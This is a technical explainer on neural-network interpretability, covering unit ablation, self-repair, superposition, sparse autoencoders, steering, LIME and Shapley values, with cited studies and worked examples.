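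Network dissection had labelled the top four ski resort units as snow, mountains, houses and trees. The evidence for these labels is weaker than the evidence that the group is important. Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked up the labels afterwards. The labels suit ski resorts, but the "snow" unit could still matter because of something else that activates it.

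Some further evidence comes from adversarial attacks, which alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice but change the network's answer. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original or new class.

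### Units in image generators

An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its activations come before the picture, so a "tree unit" in a generator may help produce trees but can't be detecting them. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network (GAN) that drew churches. A GAN's generator is trained to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. They ranked the units in one layer by their IoU with the trees in the finished pictures. Ablating the top 20 removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

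This supports the labels better than the ski resort experiment does, because the researchers chose the units by label and what vanished matched the label. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the generator must have other ways to draw trees.

The method comes from *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which defines the average causal effect of a set of units on an object as the amount of the object in the picture when the units are forced on, minus the amount when they are forced off. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units per object removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. The researchers suspect the generator had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room.

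They also used ablation to reduce visual faults in generated pictures. A person took about ten minutes to pick out 20 units whose top pictures contained obvious faults. The Fréchet inception distance measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from photographs. Ablating the 20 chosen units lowered it from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation.

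Forcing units on had more varied effects. When the researchers forced on 20 door units at one spot on a church, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that fitted the building. The same values in the sky or on a tree produced no door. Later layers evidently suppress the signal where a door would make no sense, so a unit's effect depends on the rest of the picture.

### Testing descriptions of language-model neurons

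*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. The first test checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 against new sentences. Precision was only 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence.

The researchers next grouped neurons with similar descriptions, such as those about numbers, verbs or places, and chose tasks that depended on the concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They swapped in activations from another prompt for a growing share of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose descriptions scored highest, and checked whether the answer changed to suit the other prompt. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen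 at random. Those described as responding to numbers had a somewhat larger effect.

The swapping method itself worked, since neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. But the audit found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. It also found no evidence that GPT-4's descriptions identify neurons with the roles described.

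GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in 2023, so the error rates may not apply to newer models or newer methods of description. Later intervention studies have mostly tested other ways of choosing units. In four newer models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, Ahmad and colleagues found that setting just one or two neurons to the values they took on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the correct verdict, true or false.

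Ahmad and colleagues labelled neurons by the words whose scores each one raises or lowers most, but did not test written descriptions. Many neurons with labels about truth or falsity had no effect on the verdict, or pushed it towards the wrong answer. So although a neuron can be important on its own, its label may not show whether it is.

### Redundancy and self-repair

A small effect after an ablation does not prove that a unit was unimportant. Suppose two units both respond to snow, and the next layer uses whichever activation is higher. Ablating either one may change nothing, while ablating both removes the snow signal. Some training methods encourage this redundancy, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to a layer, ablating a single unit in that layer did much less damage to any class.

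Removing units in groups helps to expose redundancy. Zhou and colleagues chose units one at a time, each time the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups of the same size made almost no difference.

In language models, later layers can also make up for the loss. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons. Each part adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguished a layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the top-scoring token's score while everything else stays fixed, from its total effect, which includes the resulting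 changes in later layers. In a model with 7 billion parameters that was recalling facts, the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers lost information they would have used. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer raised the token's score by more than before, and late blocks of neurons that normally lower the score lowered it by less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the score.

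Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution.

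Part of the self-repair came from rescaling rather than from other heads or neurons. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this. Self-repair may not be limited to language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, reports cases in which performance dropped right after an ablated layer and recovered by the final output. In one of the models, though, ablating early layers usually did lasting damage.

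Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one, in which nothing reacts to the damage at all. They found that the contribution of a later neuron to the verdict follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose applied to the important neuron upstream, and own and γ are constants. If a later neuron has an own value of 1 and a slope γ of −2, it lowers the margin for the correct verdict by 1 at the normal dose of 1 and raises it by 1 at a dose of 0. The same formula gives both results, but someone who compared only these two runs would conclude that the neuron had changed its behavior to compensate.

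They tested 81 downstream neurons and combinations of neurons. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, and was negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The researchers had picked these 81 for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other neurons and combinations.

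Other evidence suggests that opposition between parts of a model is normal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. If a later layer would have cancelled some of a unit's output anyway, removing the unit changes the model's output less than the unit's direct effect suggests.

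### Activations that never occur normally

A large effect from an ablation can also mislead. If the ablation gives a unit a value it never has in normal use, later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, and the output may go wrong for reasons unrelated to the unit's usual role. Rushing and Nanda measured one such side effect in a small language model. On the tokens where one attention head mattered most, setting its output to zero shrank the final scaling factor every time, and replacing the output with one from unrelated text shrank it 91% of the time. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping.

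Swaps reduce this problem because every inserted value is one that the unit produces for some input. The combination of that value with the rest of the network's activity may still be unnatural. After a swap in the example about years, one neuron has its value for 2000 while the rest of the network is processing 2023.

Researchers can check for general damage by ablating other units in the same way. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) did this in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They chose units with a method borrowed from brain imaging. They looked for units for reasoning about other people's beliefs by comparing activations on ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics units, they compared activations on hard and easy sums.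 They then ablated the top 1% of units from each comparison and tested the models on multiple-choice questions.

Ablating these units did no significantly greater damage than ablating random units or the 1% ranked lowest. On one mathematics test, ablating the lowest-ranked units did the most damage. Ablating the units chosen with arithmetic even did more damage on questions about beliefs than ablating the units chosen with stories about beliefs. Twenty stories and simple addition and subtraction may be too narrow a basis for finding the right units. Using zero as the replacement value may also have affected the results. Activations at this point in a transformer can be strongly negative, so setting a low-ranked unit to zero can be a large change.

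## Units that respond to several things, and attempts to separate them

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The ResNet-50 channel that responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals, looks like an example. A short label leaves out part of what such a unit does, and ablating the unit can disturb several things at once.

How common these units are depends on the network and on what people count as unrelated. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons match a single recognisable feature of the input, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a unit always form one concept, whether or not people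 have a word for it. The channel for snow and dogs, for example, might be detecting a texture that both share.

### Superposition

The main explanation for polysemantic units is the hypothesis of superposition, that a network represents more learned features than it has neurons. In this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, a particular combination of activations, instead of its own neuron. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

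Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: dogs, snow and wheels. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

dogs = (1, 0), snow = (−0.5, 0.87), wheels = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the activations of the two neurons when only its feature is present. The second neuron is polysemantic because its activation rises for snow and falls for wheels. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. If only dogs are present, the reading is 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others. The unwanted −0.5 readings are called interference, and ReLU removes them here because they are negative.

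| Features present | Activations | Readings for dogs, snow, wheels | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dogs and snow | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works when one feature is present, halves the readings when two are, and loses them all when all three are. If each feature appears independently in 1% of photographs, only 0.03% of photographs contain two or more. A layer with one neuron for dogs, one for snow and none for wheels would be wrong on the 1% of photographs that contain wheels. If each feature appeared in half of all photographs, both schemes would be wrong on half of them, and superposition would have no advantage.

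*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) states the general rule that when two features each occur independently with probability p, the chance that only one appears grows in proportion to p, while the chance that both appear grows with p². Rare features therefore seldom appear together, and mutually exclusive features never do.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 to its neighbours' readings.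 Because ReLU leaves positive readings in place, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive interference as the harmful kind.

These networks show that superposition can arise from ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results would carry over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

The rotation test on AlexNet showed that random mixtures of units match fewer concepts than the units themselves. If superposition is common, well-chosen mixtures should match more concepts than either. Researchers can search for such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network with one hidden layer that they train to reproduce the activations of the model they are studying.

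The hidden layer is usually much wider than the layer it reproduces, and its units are the learned features. Given the model's activations x, the encoder computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each feature and applies ReLU, which yields the feature's activation f. The decoder has a direction d for each feature and rebuilds the original activations as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a list of constants. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

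loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once, and λ sets its strength. Multiplying each activation by ‖d‖, the length of its direction, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty just by using tiny activations and very long directions.

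In the example with two neurons, snow produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions ran along the two neurons would need two active features to reconstruct this, with a penalty of (0.5 + 0.87)λ = 1.37λ. With a single feature pointing in the direction for snow, the penalty would be λ. The penalty is therefore lower for the directions that the network used, provided that the features are seldom active together.

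In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the running total halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

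### Labels and steering

Researchers label these features much as they label neurons. To check some of the labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted each one, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all the strongest activations were references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data was all text. Like ratings of a unit's top images, these ratings measure only precision, or how often the concept is present when the feature responds. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds to its concept.

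Steering, a form of forced activation, tests whether a feature affects the output as its label suggests. Researchers fix the feature at a high or low value and let the model continue. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other mistakes in code, but not on misspellings in English prose. When researchers set it to three times its maximum, the model responded to correct code with an error message. At minus five times its maximum, the model responded to a faulty program with the result the program would have produced without the fault.

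Both values lie outside the feature's normal range, and a ReLU cannot produce the negative one. Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that steering has to exceed normal levels to have a noticeable effect, and that it often breaks the model. Steering is good evidence that a direction can change the output in the expected way, but much weaker evidence about how far the model relies on that direction at ordinary levels.

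Steering can also produce a feature's label. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave a model that processes images and text a blank white picture, added one feature's direction to the activations of its image-processing part, and asked the model what it saw. This avoids a problem with labeling a feature from the images that activate it most, which may give a feature for branches a label about birds because birds often sit on branches. They scored each label by generating pictures from it and estimating the probability that such a picture would activate the feature more than a random photograph would. For features in Gemma 3, labels from steering scored 68%, labels from the top five images scored 72% to 79%, and labels from both scored 79% to 84%.

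### Features compared with neurons

Templeton and colleagues first checked whether the features were copies of neurons. They took a random sample of features and measured each one's correlation with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron and used it to predict activations on new text. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable by this measure, though the researchers graph the scores without stating the averages. They also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

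So features are easier to describe than neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. This comparison cannot show that the features are the parts the model computes with, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking this. If the features are those parts, different autoencoders should find the same ones.

### Different autoencoders, different features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether features form a unique and complete list of units that cannot be divided further. They first moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some transferred features reduced the reconstruction error, which indicates that they carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others increased the error, which indicates that they mostly duplicated what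 was already there. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an autoencoder with 768 features.

Larger autoencoders have a different problem, because combining features lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, the penalty for a blue square is 2λ with two features but only 1.41λ with a single "blue square" feature. With three colours and three shapes, a large autoencoder may therefore learn nine combinations instead of six simple features.

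To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is approximate. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of autoencoder is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

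Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched those of the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features, and those for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

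Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. So failing to find a feature for a concept in one autoencoder is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more favourable reading. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers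 removed four times as many unstable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from one run covered nearly the same space as those from another. This can happen because many different pairs of directions define the same plane, just as a map can use north and east or north-east and north-west. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

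This explains how a feature can fail to reappear even though the information it carries is still there. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the explanation may not cover every unstable feature. The shared space is also large. By their measure, its effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so knowing that two runs share it does little to identify individual features.

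Part of the instability comes from the training method. Most of these results are for TopK autoencoders, which drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. With the original penalty, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. It is still useful to check stability as well as descriptions, because features from a GPT-2 with random weights can have convincing descriptions even though few of them reappear.

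### Problems among the most active features

Average scores give every feature equal weight, although some account for far more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ranked the features in more than 600 autoencoders by their average share of total activation. To score a description, they had a language model use only that description to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. Descriptions of the most active quarter of features scored 61.8%, and descriptions of the rest scored 64.1%.

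The 2.3-point gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven types of autoencoder. Zhang and Wang nevertheless call it hidden polysemanticity, because the features that contribute most to the reconstruction are the ones that descriptions fit least well. In the median autoencoder, the most active features also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

Such duplicates can be hard to spot from the texts that activate them. In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times respectively in the test data, and only 7 times together. But their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations tended to raise the score of the same word, "aim". Someone labelling the features from their activating texts would treat them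 as distinct, although they affect the output similarly.

### Networks with sparse neurons

Researchers can build a network whose neurons mix fewer features, instead of separating the features after training. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. In each layer, all 8,192 neurons output zero except the eight with the highest activations. An earlier design, SoLU, only reduced average activity, which could hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them.

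To score 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each one based on the texts that activated it most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron, half of which did. The score is the proportion of texts it classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary network of the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
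| Ordinary network with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

Most of the improvement comes from sparsity, since width alone gives a much smaller improvement. However, the sparse network needs eight times as many neurons as an ordinary network to predict text equally well. For the test, Korznikov and colleagues chose activating texts in proportion to activation strength, so a neuron with a second, weaker meaning could still score well.

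The network also provides some of the best evidence for superposition outside artificial tasks. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each of those drew mainly on about 150 sparse neurons. Compressing the layer produced polysemantic neurons, including one that combined parts of the body, verbs after "they", words that follow "together", and expressions of time.

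The results for sparse autoencoders were less encouraging. Every output of a sparse layer is a sum of at most eight known directions, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. Yet when Korznikov and colleagues trained one with the right number of features and the right sparsity, the average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest feature was only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the output, reached 0.709. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well using directions that differ from those the network uses.

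### Choosing between neurons and learned features

In image classifiers, many individual units already match a concept, so they are a reasonable place to start. In ordinary language models, learned features are easier to describe than neurons, and steering has shown that some of them can change the output as their labels suggest. But neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, so two researchers studying Llama 3 8B examine the same neurons, while their autoencoders may share less than a third of their features. A claim about a learned feature is therefore safer if the feature reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Ahmad and colleagues also found that single neurons can matter a great deal for verdicts on true and false statements. In the Sparse Transformer, the neurons are themselves easy to describe, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a large model.

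Some concepts cannot be isolated by a single neuron or a single learned feature. With ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Zhang and colleagues proved that several features together can isolate a concept that no single feature can, such as a cluster of examples surrounded by other examples. They also proved that some concepts cannot be isolated however many features the autoencoder has. If the examples of a concept form a ring around something else, any region bounded by flat surfaces that contains the whole ring also contains its centre.

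## Explaining one prediction by changing the input

Researchers can explain a single prediction by changing the input and keeping the model fixed, rather than changing a unit as in ablation. This requires no access to weights or activations, so it works on any model they can query, including decision trees and commercial models that return only an answer.

### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how the class score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered that probability and, if the ball was still visible, changed the top prediction to "tennis ball".

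Zeiler and Fergus also found that, in a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. A strongly active channel can therefore be a poor guide to what the prediction depended on.

As with ablation, choosing a replacement value for occlusion is difficult because the network also processes the grey square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses a patch of random pixels instead.

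Covering one part at a time also gives misleading scores when parts work together. Suppose a loan model estimates an applicant's chance of approval as

f = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.2ab

where a is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and b is 1 if the applicant has savings. The result is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only a job, 0.3 with only savings and 0.8 with both. For an applicant with both, removing the job lowers the result by 0.5 and removing the savings lowers it by 0.3. These drops add up to 0.8, but removing both lowers the result by only 0.6, because occlusion counts the joint bonus of 0.2 twice. The opposite happens if either feature would be enough on its own. As with redundant units, removing just one then changes nothing, so both score zero.

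### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many combinations of features from the input and fits a simple surrogate model to the resulting predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for text and images.

LIME first describes the input with binary features that people can understand. For text, these are usually the words. For an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. Each feature is 1 if the word or patch is present and 0 if LIME has deleted the word or greyed out the patch. The classifier may use different features.

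LIME then creates thousands of altered versions of the input. For each one it picks at random how many features to keep and which ones, and it records the classifier's output. Versions closer to the original get more weight, according to

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

where D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the altered version z, and σ is the width of the neighborhood. Finally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

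Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z′ is the list of ones and zeros for version z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the surrogate's complexity. If the classifier outputs 0.7 for a version and the surrogate outputs 0.5, the squared error is 0.04. This adds 0.036 to the sum if the version has a weight of 0.9, but only 0.004 if the weight is 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for surrogates with at most K features and to infinity for all others. Checking every set of K features would take too long, so LIME selects the features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most feature weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the selected features.

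The surrogate's weights are the explanation. In one example, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so it was a spurious cue.

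Ribeiro and colleagues note that the chosen on/off features cannot describe some model behavior. For instance, the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". They also note that a linear surrogate will not fit well if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

### Recovering features known to matter

To test whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models for which they knew those features. They used two collections of 2,000 product reviews, one for books and one for DVDs, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. On each collection they trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, both limited to ten words per review. LIME then explained every test prediction with up to ten words, based on 15,000 altered versions of the review. They measured recall, the share of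 the words the model used that appeared in the explanation.

LIME's recall was above 90% for both models on both collections. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees because changing a single word often had no effect. Occlusion has the same weakness with redundant features.

The test supports LIME in a favourable setting. Both models used the words in a review but not their order, much like LIME's on/off features. Recall also isn't reduced by irrelevant words. If a prediction depended on three words, an explanation that listed those three and seven irrelevant ones would score 100%.

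A second test covered more complex models, including random forests of 1,000 decision trees. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. They then checked whether the surrogate identified the same predictions as untrustworthy. LIME's F1 score for identifying trustworthy predictions was between 91.8% and 96.7% across four kinds of model and both collections, compared with 45.0% to 58.1% for the greedy method. The strongest alternative, which approximates the whole classifier and takes the slope of that approximation at the input, scored between 81.7% and 94.3%.

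### Differences between runs

LIME generates its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this randomness. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tested it on a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 altered inputs each time, and kept the top five features from each run. Only three features appeared in every explanation.

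The variation was greater for a recurrent network that predicted sepsis from hospital records. The network received 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 input features. The researchers scored the overlap between the top five features from different runs by intersection over union, so two lists that share two features score 0.25. The average score was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so a doctor who ran LIME twice would typically get mostly different features.

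S-LIME reduces the variation by adding altered inputs when they are needed. Before it selects a feature, it tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up would probably survive another random sample. If the lead, relative to the noise, is half as large as the test requires, S-LIME uses four times as many inputs. With up to 100,000 altered inputs, the agreement for the two sepsis patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78. A repeatable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model, and the researchers doubted that a linear model with a few features was suitable for approximating a recurrent network.

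### The width of the neighborhood

More samples cannot remove LIME's dependence on the width σ, which determines how much the distant versions count. In the loan example, suppose LIME tries all four combinations of job and savings equally often, without a complexity penalty, and each removed feature multiplies a version's weight by r. The surrogate's weights are then

job = 0.3 + 0.2 ÷ (1 + r), savings = 0.1 + 0.2 ÷ (1 + r)

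With a very narrow neighborhood, r is close to 0 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, the same as with occlusion. With a very wide neighborhood, r is close to 1 and the weights are 0.4 and 0.2. Both pairs of weights describe the model correctly, but at different scales.

The difference can be much larger. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) considers a model that assigns one class to a middle band of values and another class to everything on either side. The output changes steeply within a narrow neighborhood near one edge of the band. A neighborhood wide enough to include both edges averages the rise at one edge with the fall at the other.

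For tabular data, LIME's default neighborhood is hardly local. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the software divides each feature's values into four bins with equal shares of the data, and treats a feature as matching the original if its value falls in the same bin. It samples the bins for each altered version at random, so a version matches the original on only a quarter of its features on average. With the default kernel width, even a version that differs on every feature has 51% of the weight of one that matches on all of them.

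Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that a poorly chosen width can make LIME miss a feature that matters. They studied a variant of LIME that weights altered inputs by their actual distance from the original. For a linear model, each of the surrogate's weights is proportional to the model's own weight for that feature, so features the model ignores get a weight of zero. However, the ratio between the two weights varies by feature and depends on the width. In their example, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. At a width of 1, the surrogate's weights for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features had equally strong effects. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ was zero.

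A very narrow neighborhood makes the explanation more local but less stable. *GLIME* (2023) traces much of LIME's instability on images to narrow neighborhoods, which give almost no weight to most altered versions of the image. In 2025, *Green LIME* still described the choice of neighborhood width as an open question.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the choice of a width by averaging over every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each increases the payout by some amount. That amount depends on who has already joined, so each player's share is the average of their increases over all possible orders.

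To explain a prediction, the features take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the payout. For the applicant with a job and savings, compared with a baseline in which both are zero, there are two orders:

| Order | Added by job | Added by savings |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Savings first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

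The values add up to 0.6, the difference between the applicant's result and the baseline's. The joint bonus of 0.2 is split equally.

With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of the M! possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange those features and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after i.

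*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives an example that shows how Shapley values differ from occlusion. A model's sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. If a patient has both, removing either symptom raises the score by 3, so occlusion gives each symptom −3. In the Shapley calculation, a symptom changes the score by 5 if it is added first and by −3 if it is added second, which averages to 1. The two Shapley values add up to the patient's score of 2, but they don't show that either symptom alone would raise the score by 5.

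### Estimating Shapley values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the features. M features have 2^M subsets, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, partly because these values are the only scores of their kind that satisfy a particular list of conditions.

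Kernel SHAP estimates them by regression. Like LIME, it switches features on and off, records the outputs and fits a linear surrogate. It has no complexity penalty, and it weights a version with s of the M features present by

(M − 1) ÷ [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

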